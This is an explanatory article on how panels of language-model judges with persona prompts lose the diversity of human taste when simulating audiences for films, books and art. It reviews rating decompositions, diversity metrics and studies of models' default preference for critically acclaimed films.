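# Loss of taste diversity in panels of language-model judges of creative work

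## How simulated panels work and how much human tastes differ

A simulated panel is a group of language-model agents whose pooled answers stand in for those of an audience. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text, and often images or video, and write text in reply. To predict how an audience will receive a film script, someone can instruct a model to answer as a retired teacher, then as a teenage gamer, then as several hundred other people, and collect a rating each time. The same method works for books, songs and artworks. It is quick and cheap, and nobody has to recruit an audience. Real people disagree a great deal about creative work, so the panel's value as a forecast depends on whether its agents disagree in the same way.

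### From persona to score

The panel's maker first writes persona prompts, which tell the model which person to play. A demographic persona lists only traits such as age, sex, race, education and income, for example a 52-year-old woman in Ohio with a college degree. A data-grounded persona starts from a real person's records, such as past film ratings, purchases, survey answers or an interview. The model playing one such person is a simulated judge.

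Each judge then gets the work or a substitute for it. A short story can fit in the prompt whole. For a film, the judge may get only a synopsis or a script, though some newer systems can process the finished film. The prompt asks for a rating on a fixed scale or a choice between two works, often with a few sentences of review. Finally, the panel's maker combines the answers into an average, a distribution, or a breakdown by age and sex.

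A panel of 500 judges is usually one model answering 500 times. Its judges can differ only through their persona prompts and the randomness in how the model picks its words. They share what the model learned from raw text and from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and please raters. The model also has a default taste, which is how it ranks a list of films, for example, when it isn't given a persona. If the persona prompts change the answers only a little, every judge on the panel has some version of this default taste. If prompts aren't enough, the panel's maker can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen dataset, here of human ratings, answers or clicks.

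Film-makers can already buy products of this kind. In March 2026, the streaming company VersusMedia (2026) launched FilmPilot.ai, which it says takes a screenplay and returns, in about 24 hours, simulated reviews from a diverse group of virtual viewers, with demographic breakdowns, storyboards and a budget estimate. Prices run from $79 to $749. AlgoVerde advertises a similar service to media companies, with thousands of simulated viewers. In September 2026, iScreeningRoom (2026), which has run online test screenings with human audiences for more than ten years, opened a trial version of aiScreeningRoom. The company says this system analyses the entire film and predicts an audience score, and that it has checked the predictions against real audiences. The announcement does not mention personas, so the system may predict the score directly, without a panel. All of these claims come from the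 makers' own publicity, and VersusMedia's announcement includes no comparison with real viewers.

### The four parts of a rating

To see what a panel could get wrong, it helps to take a human rating apart. People who build recommender systems, the programs that suggest what to watch next, have long done this. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (2026), a paper on film recommendation, starts from the usual baseline: the overall average rating, plus a correction for the film, plus a correction for the user, because some users rate conservatively and others generously. Fold the first two together, add what the baseline leaves out, and the formula is:

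rating = work mean + the person's leniency + individual taste component + noise

The work mean is the average rating a population gives a work. Leniency is how far a person's ratings average above or below other people's across all works. The individual taste component is the stable part of a rating that is specific to that person and that work, after subtracting the work mean and the person's leniency. By construction, it averages zero across the people who rate a work and across the works a person rates. Noise is the part of a rating that would change if the same person rated the same work again next month.

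Suppose three people rate three films from 1 to 10, and assume for now that the ratings contain no noise. The number in brackets is the individual taste component.

| | Thriller | Slow drama | Musical | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 (+1) | 3 (−3) | 9 (+2) | +1 |
| Ben | 8 (+1) | 4 (−1) | 6 (0) | 0 |
| Chloe | 4 (−2) | 8 (+4) | 3 (−2) | −1 |
| Work mean | 7 | 5 | 6 | |

Chloe's 8 for the slow drama is the film's mean of 5, minus 1 because she is a harsh rater, plus 4 because this is her sort of film. If she watched it again and gave it a 7, the one-point difference would be noise.

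If we replace the three people with simulated judges that have the right work means and leniencies but no individual taste, the judges give the slow drama 6, 5 and 4. The average is 5, which is correct, and the averages of the other two films are correct too. But all three judges now put the thriller first and the drama last, whereas the real Chloe puts the drama first by a wide margin. The spread of a work's ratings, meaning their standard deviation around the work mean, also falls from 2.16 points among the real people to 0.82 on the panel. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a spread ratio of 0.38. A ratio below 1 means the panel has compressed the ratings.

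Fixing the spread of scores would not by itself restore Chloe's taste to the panel. If one judge scored every film 2.65 points higher and another scored every film 2.65 points lower, the spread ratio for the drama would rise to 1, but all three judges would still rank the films identically.

Individual taste is by far the largest source of variation in this toy table. The squared deviations from the overall average of 6 add up to 52, of which taste accounts for 40 and the films and leniency for 6 each. These numbers are invented, but real ratings show a similar imbalance.

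### How large the parts are

Books are the most extreme case. In *Are some books better than others?*, Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025) collected 566,121 ratings that 67,012 Goodreads users gave to 49,674 books. Differences between books accounted for 3.53% of the variance in ratings and differences between readers for 30.28%. The researchers conclude that a rating carries far more information about the reviewer than about the book, and recommend "extreme perspectivism" about literary merit.

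The first half of that is right, but the 30% measures how far readers' average ratings differ from one another, which is leniency in the four-part formula, not taste. A user who gives every book five stars adds to the 30% without revealing which books they prefer. When Rosenbusch and Korthals dropped users who had given every book the same rating, the readers' share fell to 23.14%. Individual taste must be part of the 66% that their model leaves unexplained, where it is mixed with noise.

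Among the 5,464 users who had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews, the share of variation in ratings explained by the book roughly doubled, to 7.67%, and the share explained by the reader dropped to 18.19%. So practised reviewers agree more about which books are good and are more alike in how generously they rate. But the unexplained share rose to about 74%. Some of that could be sharper personal taste, but we can't tell from these data.

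The 3.53% is probably also a low estimate of how much books differ. Goodreads users mostly pick books they expect to like, so people who would hate a book rarely rate it. The site also does not check whether raters have read the book.

A contest helps us understand the remainder better for films. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million ratings by 480,189 customers and offered a million dollars to whoever could cut the error of its predictions by 10%. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012) lists the typical errors of the various methods, in stars. Predicting the overall average every time gives an error of 1.1296. Predicting each film's mean reduces it to 1.0528, adding each customer's leniency reduces it to 0.9841, and the winning entry reached 0.8567 on a test set with matching statistical properties. Comparing the squared errors gives the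 share of variance each method explains. Film means account for 1 − (1.0528/1.1296)², or about 13%, film means and leniency together for about 24%, and the winner's model for about 42%.

The 18 points between 24% and 42% come mostly from inferring a customer's tastes from their other ratings, with some help from changes in ratings over time. They are a rough minimum for the share due to individual taste, and that minimum is already larger than the share due to the films themselves. Feuerverger and colleagues think the winning score is close to the best anyone could achieve with these data, so the other 58% may be largely noise, or taste that can't be inferred from past ratings.

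Visual art gives the clearest evidence that the remainder holds real preferences. LAPIS is a public dataset in which 555 people rated 11,723 artworks from 0 to 100, with 24 ratings per work and a median of 479 works per person. Higashi (2026) reanalysed it with nine other datasets in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*. After subtracting each picture's mean and each rater's mean, 62% of the variance remained. To check for stable taste, Higashi split the artworks into halves and computed how much higher each rater scored abstract works than figurative ones in each half. The results for the two halves had a correlation of 0.96, so at least part of the 62% reflects a stable preference for abstract or figurative art.

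Higashi's other datasets include two of photographs (AADB and EVA) and one of jokes (Jester). For these, the leniency figures below are what remains after subtracting the other two shares.

| Ratings of | Work means | Leniency | Taste and noise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books, all users | 3.5% | 30% | 66% | Rosenbusch and Korthals |
| Books, practised reviewers | 7.7% | 18% | 74% | Rosenbusch and Korthals |
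| Films (Netflix) | 13% | 11% | 76% | Feuerverger and colleagues |
| Artworks (LAPIS) | 38% with leniency | – | 62% | Higashi |
| Photographs (AADB) | 46% | 8% | 46% | Higashi |
| Photographs (EVA) | 26% | 25% | 49% | Higashi |
| Jokes (Jester) | 8% | 32% | 60% | Higashi |

The rows are hard to compare directly because the scales differ and only some raters chose what they rated. Still, taste and noise together account for about half or more of the variance in every row.

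Separating stable personal taste from noise requires the same person to rate the same thing twice, and few datasets include repeat ratings. In XPASS-Vis, 129 people, mainly university students in Japan and China, rated 2,345 of the LAPIS artworks and saw twelve of them a second time. First and second ratings correlated at about 0.6, so roughly 40% of the variation within one person's ratings is noise. An individual's ratings correlated with each picture's average rating at 0.48, and squaring that puts the shared part at about 23%. That leaves a bit over a third for stable personal taste. These estimates are rough because twelve repeats are few and people may remember their first answer. Each picture's average also rests on only a dozen or so ratings, which makes the shared part look smaller than it is. Still, the estimates suggest that personal taste was at least comparable in size to shared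 taste for these raters.

It also follows that a single rating is weak evidence of a person's taste, which shows more clearly over many works. In a dataset of face ratings that Higashi examined, seven people rated all 5,500 faces twice. After the averages were subtracted, a single rating correlated only 0.12 with its repeat. When ratings of thousands of faces were pooled, however, the pattern of which raters resembled each other was highly stable, at 0.975.

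### Types, tails and who was asked

Readers might fall into a few camps, each with its own standards, in which case a panel would need only one good judge per camp. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) found something like this for short stories in *The Reader is the Metric*. They used five datasets with 1,471 stories, some by people and some by AI, and 101 readers. For each reader, they trained a small statistical model to predict which of two stories that reader preferred, using 17 measurable features of the text such as sentence length, range of vocabulary and swings in emotional tone. They then grouped the readers by the features that mattered most in each model, which produced two profiles. Surface-focused readers, mostly lay people, gave weight to readability and to rich vocabulary and syntax. Holistic readers, mostly critics and other experts, gave weight to the development of themes,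 rhetorical variety and emotional movement.

However, a reader's profile largely coincides with the dataset they came from. Readers in both lay datasets fell mainly into the first group and readers in both expert datasets mainly into the second, with creative-writing students split between them. Each dataset also had its own stories and scoring sheet. The lay business students, who preferred the AI text about 58% of the time, were comparing a small model's output with ordinary film synopses. The experts who preferred the AI text about 2% of the time were comparing larger models' output with stories from *The New Yorker*. Differences between the readers probably explain part of that gap, but it is impossible to tell how much from these data.

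What look like two groups of raters can also be two halves of a smooth range, as Higashi found for visual art. LAPIS raters differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. Their preferences formed a single hump centred slightly on the figurative side, but 28% of raters leaned towards abstract art. By a stricter measure, which combines all of a rater's preferences, 9.6% of raters had tastes that were on balance opposed to the crowd's, so the average rating is a misleading guide to what those raters like.

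When the 129 students of XPASS-Vis rated the same artworks, only 3.1% were dissenters on the strict measure. Higashi cut LAPIS down to 129 raters to check whether the smaller sample could explain this, and large individual differences remained. The cause could be culture, recruitment, age or the rating scale, but two samples are too few to tell. The amount of diversity a panel should aim for therefore depends on whom it represents, even for a fixed set of pictures. It needs about one dissenter in ten to represent the LAPIS raters, but only about one in thirty to represent the students.

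A panel's maker also cannot supply the dissenters by writing a few contrarian personas. The students rated fashion and landscape images too, and those whose preferences ran opposite to the main direction of taste in one domain were no more likely than other students to show this reversal in another.

Demographic traits do not help much either. Higashi could predict a LAPIS rater's preference for abstract art very well from that person's estimated taste profile, but the profile held no usable information about the person's age or sex. In *Our taste in movies is highly idiosyncratic*, Wallisch and Whritner (2017) asked more than 3,000 people to rate the films they had seen from a list of about 200. Two people's ratings of the same film differed by 1.25 stars on average, on a scale from 0 to 4, and neither age nor gender had much effect on how far people agreed (the sample skewed young, which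 weakens the result for age). A product that gets its variety from demographic breakdowns could therefore simulate the average taste of every age group and income band perfectly and still miss most of the disagreement, because most of it is between people who share the same demographic traits.

Critics in the same study agreed with one another fairly strongly, but a critic's ratings predicted an ordinary viewer's ratings no better than those of another randomly chosen viewer did. A panel whose judges all rated like critics would therefore look consistent and informed but be a poor guide to public taste.

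### What a faithful panel would have to reproduce

Matching each work's average score is the easiest requirement to check and the least demanding, as the three simulated judges showed. A faithful panel also needs realistic proportions of harsh and generous raters. Most importantly, its judges' individual tastes should be as consistent and varied as people's. A judge who loves one slow drama should tend to love the next, and the share of judges who rank works in the reverse order from the majority should be about the same as in the audience the panel represents. Making the model's answers more random would widen the spread of scores, but only by adding noise, so a judge who loved the first drama would be no more likely to love the second.

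Taste collapse is the loss of differences between simulated judges that exist between the people they stand for. One measure of it is coverage, the share of real people who have at least one simulated judge close to them in taste or behaviour. Low coverage does little harm when nearly everybody mildly enjoys a film. It does far more harm with a polarizing work, which many people rate very high and many very low. If half an audience gives a film 9 and the other half gives it 1, a panel on which every judge gives it 5 has the average exactly right but matches nobody's opinion. A cult work, with a small devoted following and an indifferent or hostile majority, is harder still. The devotees are the people who will buy the tickets, but they may be one viewer in twenty, too few to move the average much.

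## How lost diversity is measured

Most published tests of simulated respondents would miss taste collapse, because it can leave every average unchanged. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, reviewed 52 studies that favour using language models in place of human respondents. In 35 of them, the researchers checked only averages or other group-level figures. They compared the distributions of answers in eleven, and compared predictions with the same person's answers to several questions in only six.

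### Spread and the range of answers

Suppose ten people rate a film from 1 to 5, and two panels of ten simulated judges rate it too.

| | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Spread ratio | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 3.4 | 1.56 | – | 3.85 |
| Panel A | 3 six times, 4 four times | 3.4 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 1.92 |
| Panel B | 1 four times, 5 six times | 3.4 | 1.96 | 1.25 | 1.92 |

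All three averages are 3.4, but four people in the audience love the film and two hate it, while no judge on Panel A gives it a very high or very low score. Panel A's standard deviation is 0.49 and the audience's is 1.56, so the spread ratio is 0.31.

The last column is a count of the answers in use that gives rare answers less weight. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the group giving each answer, then:

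effective number of answers = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

The score is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each answer. The audience scores 1/(0.2² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.4²) = 1/0.26 = 3.85, and Panel A scores 1/(0.6² + 0.4²) = 1/0.52 = 1.92. Scores range from 1, when everyone in a group gives the same answer, to 5, when the group splits evenly over all five answers. Ecologists use the same formula to count species in a forest where a few kinds of tree outnumber the rest.

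Panel B shows why it helps to have both numbers. Like Panel A, it splits 60:40 between two answers, so its effective number is also 1.92. But those answers are 1 and 5, so its ratings spread further than the audience's. The effective number doesn't reflect this wider spread, and the spread ratio doesn't reflect how many different answers a panel gives.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared real people with simulated versions of them. On a scale of quantitative skill, the two groups had almost the same average, 3.579 for the people and 3.573 for the simulations. The simulations varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.355 compared with 0.451 for the people, which gives a spread ratio of 0.79. On the corresponding scale for intuitive skill, the spread ratio was better, at 0.96, but the simulated average was 0.24 too high.

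Larger losses are common. Ahn and colleagues re-examined simulated answers to four sets of survey questions. The median spread ratio was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 in three of them and 0.99 in the fourth, a political survey, though that last figure rests on only four questions and a much older model, GPT-3. The models also gave fewer effective answers than people did on at least 94% of the questions outside the political survey, as measured by a related formula based on entropy. On 28 questions, the model gave the same answer for every simulated person.

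A panel can have a spread ratio below 1 without losing people's tastes. Suppose 40% of the variance in an audience's ratings of a film is noise, and each judge gives the rating that its person would give on average over many viewings. The judges would reproduce every stable difference between people but have only 60% of the human variance, so the spread ratio would be √0.6, or about 0.77. Any method that makes a best guess for each person leaves out this noise. In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), ordinary statistical models trained on human answers matched the average answers almost exactly, but their predictions varied far too little. Noise alone is a less plausible explanation for a ratio of 0.5, since it would have to make up three-quarters of the human variance.

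The ratio can also be too high. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) describes an attempt to fix panels with ratios of around 0.5 by asking the model for a distribution of answers with probabilities instead of a single answer. The match to human data improved in all three model families tested, but the ratio overshot to between 1.26 and 1.37. Changing the randomness of the model's word choice left the ratio at about 0.5. The researchers' explanation is that the missing variation was between personas, and extra randomness only varies the answers within each persona.

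A distribution can also have the wrong shape, such as one peak where the audience is split into two groups. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models repeat a 2010 experiment on how Korean shoppers chose instant noodles. They found that a model could match the human averages well and still be further from the human distribution than a simple baseline computed from the human data.

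All these checks deal with one work at a time and do not depend on which judge gave which rating. If the judges on a panel swapped ratings at random, separately for each film, every mean, spread ratio and effective number would stay the same, but any consistent individual tastes would be gone. Detecting this loss requires looking at each judge's ratings across films.

### Coverage

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, measure diversity geometrically. A person's answers to two questions can be plotted as a point on a sheet of graph paper, and their answers to 44 questions as a point in a space with 44 dimensions. People who answer alike are close together, and a population is a cloud of points. For taste, each film would be one dimension and each viewer's ratings would be one point. A faithful panel's cloud would have the same position and structure as the human one.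 Xiao and colleagues call it "persona collapse" when a panel fails to achieve this because judges with distinct personas converge on a narrow range of behaviour.

The first measure is coverage, which *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) introduced to test whether image generators produce the full variety of real pictures. Each real person is the centre of a ball whose radius is the distance to the fifth-closest other person. The panel covers that person if at least one judge falls inside the ball.

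coverage = people with at least one judge inside their ball / all people

The balls are centred on the people's points because simulated points are more likely to be outliers. A simulated judge with bizarre answers would have no close neighbours, so its ball would be very large, and a few such judges could appear to cover half the audience.

The same difficulty remains, in a milder form, for people with unusual tastes. The example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, whose three simulated judges lack individual taste, has only three people, so each person's ball has to reach the closest other person instead of the fifth-closest. Chloe's ball has a radius of 6.4 points, her distance from Ben. Her own judge is 4.9 points away, so the panel covers her, although that judge puts the slow drama last and she puts it first. Ana's ball has a radius of only 3.3 points, also her distance from Ben, and the nearest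 judge is 3.7 points away, so the panel misses her. In a sample of thousands, Chloe would have other viewers closer to her and therefore a smaller ball. But the measure will always be easiest to satisfy where people are sparse, which is probably where the fans of a cult work are.

Coverage also doesn't measure proportions. If half an audience gives every film 5 and the other half gives every film 1, a panel with 99 judges who score like one half and a single judge who scores like the other still covers everybody.

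Finally, the right target depends on the size of the panel. Naeem and colleagues worked out the coverage to expect from a perfect panel, meaning a random sample from the same population as the people. With N people, M judges and balls that reach the k-th closest person, it is:

expected coverage = 1 − [(N−1) × … × (N−k)] / [(M+N−1) × … × (M+N−k)]

For the 2,058 people and 1,144 judges in *The Chameleon's Limit*, with k = 5, this comes to 0.89. Doubling the panel would raise it to 0.98.

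### Clustering

A panel might reach much of the human cloud but consist of a few tight clumps of near-identical judges with gaps between them. The Hopkins statistic detects such clumping. It uses random locations in the smallest box that contains all the judges, and an equal number of judges picked at random. For each location, w is the distance to the nearest judge. For each picked judge, u is the distance to the nearest other judge.

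H = sum of w / (sum of w + sum of u)

For example, if trees grow at random over a field, a random spot is about as far from the nearest tree as a tree is from its nearest neighbour, and H is about 0.5. If they grow in clumps, most random spots are in open ground far from any tree, while each tree has another beside it, so H rises towards 1. In an evenly planted orchard, H falls below 0.5. In *Will the Real Hopkins Statistic Please Stand Up?*, Wright (2022) computed average H values of 0.79 for redwood seedlings, which grow in clusters, 0.48 for a stand of Japanese pine saplings, and 0.21 for the regularly spaced cells of an insect's tissue.

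However, 0.5 is a poor benchmark for questionnaires. Wright scattered points at random over a square and got an H of 0.51. When he kept only the points inside a circle, H rose to 0.75, because the random locations still came from the whole square and many landed in its empty corners. Questionnaire answers also leave corners empty, since hardly anyone claims to be both very talkative and very quiet.

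The formula also has several versions. Wright raises each distance to the power of the number of dimensions, whereas Xiao and colleagues use the plain distances. If the random locations are typically twice as far from a judge as judges are from each other, plain distances give 0.67 and squared distances give 0.80. The safest comparison is therefore between a panel's H and the value that the same formula gives for real people, which is 0.57 in this study.

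### Intrinsic dimensionality

The judges on a panel might differ only in how much they like slow films. Some would rate every slow film 5 and every fast one 1, some would do the opposite, and the rest would fall in between. Each film could still have a realistic spread of ratings and a realistic number of answers, but no judge would like slow dramas and hate slow comedies. However many films they rated, one number would be enough to describe each judge.

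Intrinsic dimensionality is the number of independent directions in which the points really vary. One can estimate it from how quickly neighbours accumulate around a point. On a line, doubling the radius of the neighbourhood doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it multiplies them by four, and in m dimensions by 2 to the power m. In a space with many dimensions, therefore, most of a point's neighbours are near the outer edge of its neighbourhood. The estimate uses the k closest neighbours of a point, where r₁ is the distance to the closest and rₖ the distance to the furthest:

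local intrinsic dimensionality = −1 / average of ln(rᵢ/rₖ)

The human respondents score 14.4, which means a typical neighbour is about 93% as far away as the furthest of the k neighbours. For a panel that scores 5, a typical neighbour is about 82% as far away as the furthest.

Noise raises the estimate. If judges answered every question at random, their answers would be unrelated, so the points would vary in every direction. A value above the human one can therefore be a sign of randomness. Human answers also contain noise, which probably accounts for some of the 14.4, so a panel without that noise would score lower even if it captured people's stable traits.

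### Results for eight models

To build their panels, Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, politics, hobbies, medical history and levels of the "big five" personality traits, such as extraversion. They discarded 856 as incomplete or inconsistent, which left 1,144 fictional personas. The current version of the paper covers eight models, down from ten in the first version, from April 2026. Each model played every persona in three tasks: a standard personality questionnaire with 44 statements, 131 moral dilemmas, and a free-form self-introduction, repeated three times. The researchers had human answers only for the personality questionnaire, from 2,058 people in a public survey dataset.

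These are the personality results:

| | Coverage | Hopkins | Dimensionality | Effective answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 | 3.69 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 2.98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 5.4 | 3.13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 3.23 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 6.5 | 3.66 |
| HER-32B | 0.49 | 0.65 | 6.9 | 2.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 3.36 |
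| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 3.02 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 4.49 |

Human coverage is 1.00 by definition, because every person lies inside their own ball. Qwen3-4B does rather well against the more realistic target of 0.89, but its judges vary in about half as many directions as people do and cluster more.

A panel's answers can vary as much as people's, or more, and still lack much of the variation that people have. MiniMax-M2 would pass a check on the number of answers (3.66, against 3.69 for humans), but it covers only 55% of the people. Qwen3-32B would pass a check for compressed answers because the variance across its panel was 1.42 times the human variance (a spread ratio of about 1.2), but it misses more than a third of the people and has one of the lowest dimensionalities.

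MiniMax-M2-Her, a model tuned for role play, has the opposite profile. Its judges are the least clustered and vary in the most directions, but almost none are close to a real person. The likely reason is randomness. In the self-introductions, the persona accounted for only about 17% of the variation in the model's language, and the rest was chance variation between attempts. Two introductions by the same persona were less alike than two by different personas.

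Xiao and colleagues also found that adding more personas helped little. This fits the coverage formula, under which the panel's size can explain a drop from 1.00 to 0.89 but not a drop to 0.44. The choice of personas could explain some of the rest. They were random combinations of attributes, not descriptions of the 2,058 people, so even a model that played each persona perfectly might not have reproduced that population.

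### Faithful personas, exaggerated groups

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the models that follow their personas most closely also have the most lifelike panels. They calculated the rank correlation between the judges' personality scores and the trait levels in their prompts, where 1 means the two orders match perfectly. They also measured the gap in scores between judges prompted to have a high level of a trait and those prompted to have a low level, using Cohen's d, which expresses the gap in within-group standard deviations.

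All the models with a correlation above 0.9 had gaps of more than 6. Personality researchers consider a gap of 2 very large. At 2, two bell curves share about a third of their area, but at 6 they share less than 1%, so the quietest extravert on the panel is likely to be more outgoing than the most sociable introvert. MiniMax-M2 had a correlation of 0.95 and a gap of 15.7. Qwen3-4B, which had the best coverage, followed its personas less closely, with a correlation of 0.81 and a gap of 4.2. MiniMax-M2-Her followed them even less closely, with a correlation of 0.41 and a gap of 1.1.

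Xiao and colleagues explain this by noting that the easiest way to make every extravert score above every introvert is to push both groups to the extremes. Small differences within each group would also increase d, and both probably contribute. The comparison with people is loose because real people are not assigned "high extraversion" before the test, and the study does not report the gap between human extraverts and introverts on the same questionnaire. A prompt that names the trait being tested is also likely to cause some exaggeration.

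### What may carry over to taste

None of the three tasks involved judging creative work, and results differ so much even between these tasks that a model's score on personality or morals is a poor guide to how it would do with films. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality, but on 17 of the 131 moral dilemmas all of its judges gave the same answer, and its effective number of answers on the dilemmas was 1.20. HER-32B's was 1.27, and it gave the neutral answer 89% of the time. Yet its dimensionality on the dilemmas was 26.7, because different personas departed from neutral on different dilemmas. Without human answers, we can't tell whether 26.7 is too high or too low. The prompt also told the judges to be impartial observers, which may have discouraged them from disagreeing. The study is also limited by its older models (Llama 3.1 is from 2024, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax-M2 are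 from October 2025) and doesn't include the strongest current ones.

The measures could carry over with little change, given the right data. Computing the distance between two viewers requires ratings of the same films from both, but most customers of a streaming service have seen only a small part of the catalogue. Subtracting each work's mean rating and each person's leniency first would also be wise, because otherwise two harsh raters with opposite tastes can appear similar.

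The loss of persona details seems likely to recur. In the self-introductions, about nine in ten judges mentioned their gender, but only about a quarter mentioned their social class. These figures come from a keyword count, which misses indirect hints, and a judge may act on a detail without mentioning it. The introductions were also repetitive in structure. Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned more of the assigned attributes than any other model, but 29% of its introductions followed the same template.

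Exaggeration could also recur with taste. A judge whose prompt describes a horror fan might give every horror film top marks, whereas real fans are often picky about the genre. Personality was an easy test in one respect, because the prompts gave levels of the same traits the questionnaire measured. A demographic persona contains no film preferences, so a panel could well cover tastes less fully than personalities.

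## The taste that models share by default

A model's default taste is how it ranks works when it isn't given a persona. Anyone building a panel needs to know what that taste is like and whether it differs between models from different companies. If it does, mixing models might restore some of the variety a panel loses.

### Acclaimed films against box-office hits

The most direct evidence comes from film. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026) tested eight models on 200 films in three sets. Eighty were critical favourites with little commercial success. They appear in the top half of *They Shoot Pictures, Don't They?*, a ranking of 1,000 films compiled from critics' lists and ballots, but not on a list of the highest-grossing films of all time. Another 80 were hits missing from the critics' ranking, and the remaining 40 were on both lists.

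Only 12 of the acclaimed films are in English and 46 came out before 1980, whereas most of the hits are recent and in English. On the film site IMDb, the typical acclaimed film has about 26,000 user votes, the typical hit 313,000, and the typical film on both lists 1.24 million. If models simply favoured whatever people discuss most online, they would strongly prefer the hits to the acclaimed films.

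The eight models were one small and one large model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Each prompt gave two titles with their release years, asked which film the model preferred, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The prompts included no persona or synopsis. Each model made 20,000 choices, in five runs of 4,000.

Two hundred films make 19,900 possible pairs, so a single run leaves most pairs untested. Jee and Shaw filled the gaps with the Bradley–Terry model, a method from 1952 for turning the results of pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each film a strength, π, and assumes that the chance of film i beating film j is:

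P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A film with strength 3 should beat a film with strength 1 in three out of four matchups. If film X beats Y 75% of the time and Y beats Z 75% of the time, their strengths are in the ratio 9:3:1, so X should beat Z 90% of the time, even if they never met. To find the strengths, a computer starts with a guess and adjusts it until each film's expected number of wins, given the opponents it faced, equals its actual number of wins. Ten wins against strong opponents therefore give a film a higher strength than ten wins against weak ones.

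The method assumes that a single ranking lies behind a model's choices, which would be false if the model often preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Only 3.8% to 12.7% of the tested triples formed such a circle, depending on the model, compared with 25% for coin flips. Rankings from separate runs of the same model also correlated at 0.83 or more, so these models have fairly stable default tastes in film.

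All eight preferred the acclaimed films to the hits:

| | Acclaimed only beat hits: small model | Large model | Films on both lists beat hits: small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4 Nano, GPT-5.4) | 70.3% | 87.8% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| Anthropic (Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6) | 65.6% | 77.7% | 79.9% | 91.4% |
| Mistral (Small 3.2, Large 3) | 77.1% | 84.1% | 89.7% | 89.0% |
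| Alibaba (Qwen2.5-Turbo, Plus) | 66.3% | 79.7% | 76.6% | 85.2% |

These figures probably understate the preference, because after the first phase of each run the program mostly compared films of similar strength, where upsets are more likely. Across all models, the top five films were *Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo*. The last three are from the acclaimed but obscure set. The bottom five included *The Angry Birds Movie* and *Cars 2*, but also one acclaimed film, the Brazilian *Twenty Years Later*, which every model ranked low.

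In all four families, the larger model had the stronger preference for acclaimed films over hits. This may be because small models know less about obscure films, such as an Indian film from 1955. That would fit the results for OpenAI and Mistral, where famous acclaimed films beat the hits about 90% of the time at either size and only the obscure ones did better with the larger model. But at Anthropic and Alibaba the famous films also gained, by about 12 and 9 points, and even a small model surely knows films like *The Godfather*. Something else changes with size in those two families, and the study can't show what it is.

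### Separating fame, ratings and acclaim

The three sets differ in age, fame and popularity as well as in acclaim, so Jee and Shaw ran four regressions, each adjusting for more of these differences than the last. They used a film's number of IMDb votes to measure how visible it is, and its IMDb user rating to measure how much the public likes it. The first two columns of numbers below give the average difference in strength, in standard deviations, between the films on both lists and, respectively, the acclaimed films and the hits. A positive number means the set is stronger than the films on both lists. The last column subtracts the second from the first to give the acclaimed films' lead over the hits.

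| Adjusted for | Acclaimed only | Hits only | Lead over hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.22 | −1.19 | 0.97 |
| Era | −0.14 | −1.14 | 1.00 |
| Era and votes | +0.64 | −0.80 | 1.44 |
| Era, votes and user rating | +0.55 | −0.15 | 0.70 |

Models do favour visible films over obscure ones. When the regression compares films with similar numbers of votes, the acclaimed films' lead over the hits grows from 1.00 to 1.44, and they overtake even the films on both lists. Jee and Shaw offer three explanations for that last result, and the data fit all three. Commercial success may add nothing once a film has acclaim, models may know too little about obscure films to rank them as high as their reputation deserves, or models may mark a film down slightly for having been a hit.

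The last row matters most for panels. User rating was the strongest predictor in the regression, and adjusting for it removed most of the hits' disadvantage. So IMDb users largely share the models' low assessment of the hits, giving the typical hit 6.98 and the typical acclaimed film 7.81. The default taste is therefore not simply the critics' taste as opposed to the public's. However, about 0.70 of the acclaimed films' original 0.97 lead remains, so critical acclaim seems to matter beyond what fame and user ratings can explain.

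I would not rely on the exact size of that remainder. People who rate an obscure classic have usually sought it out, so a multiplex audience might not enjoy an obscure classic rated 8 as much as a hit rated 8. The study also has no human participants, so we don't know how often people would choose the acclaimed films in the same matchups.

The study also used no personas, so it shows a simulated judge's default taste but not how far a persona prompt can shift it. The models saw only titles and years, so they may have relied on what they recalled of each film's reputation. An unreleased script has no reputation, so a judge reading one may show this preference more weakly, or may favor scripts that resemble acclaimed films.

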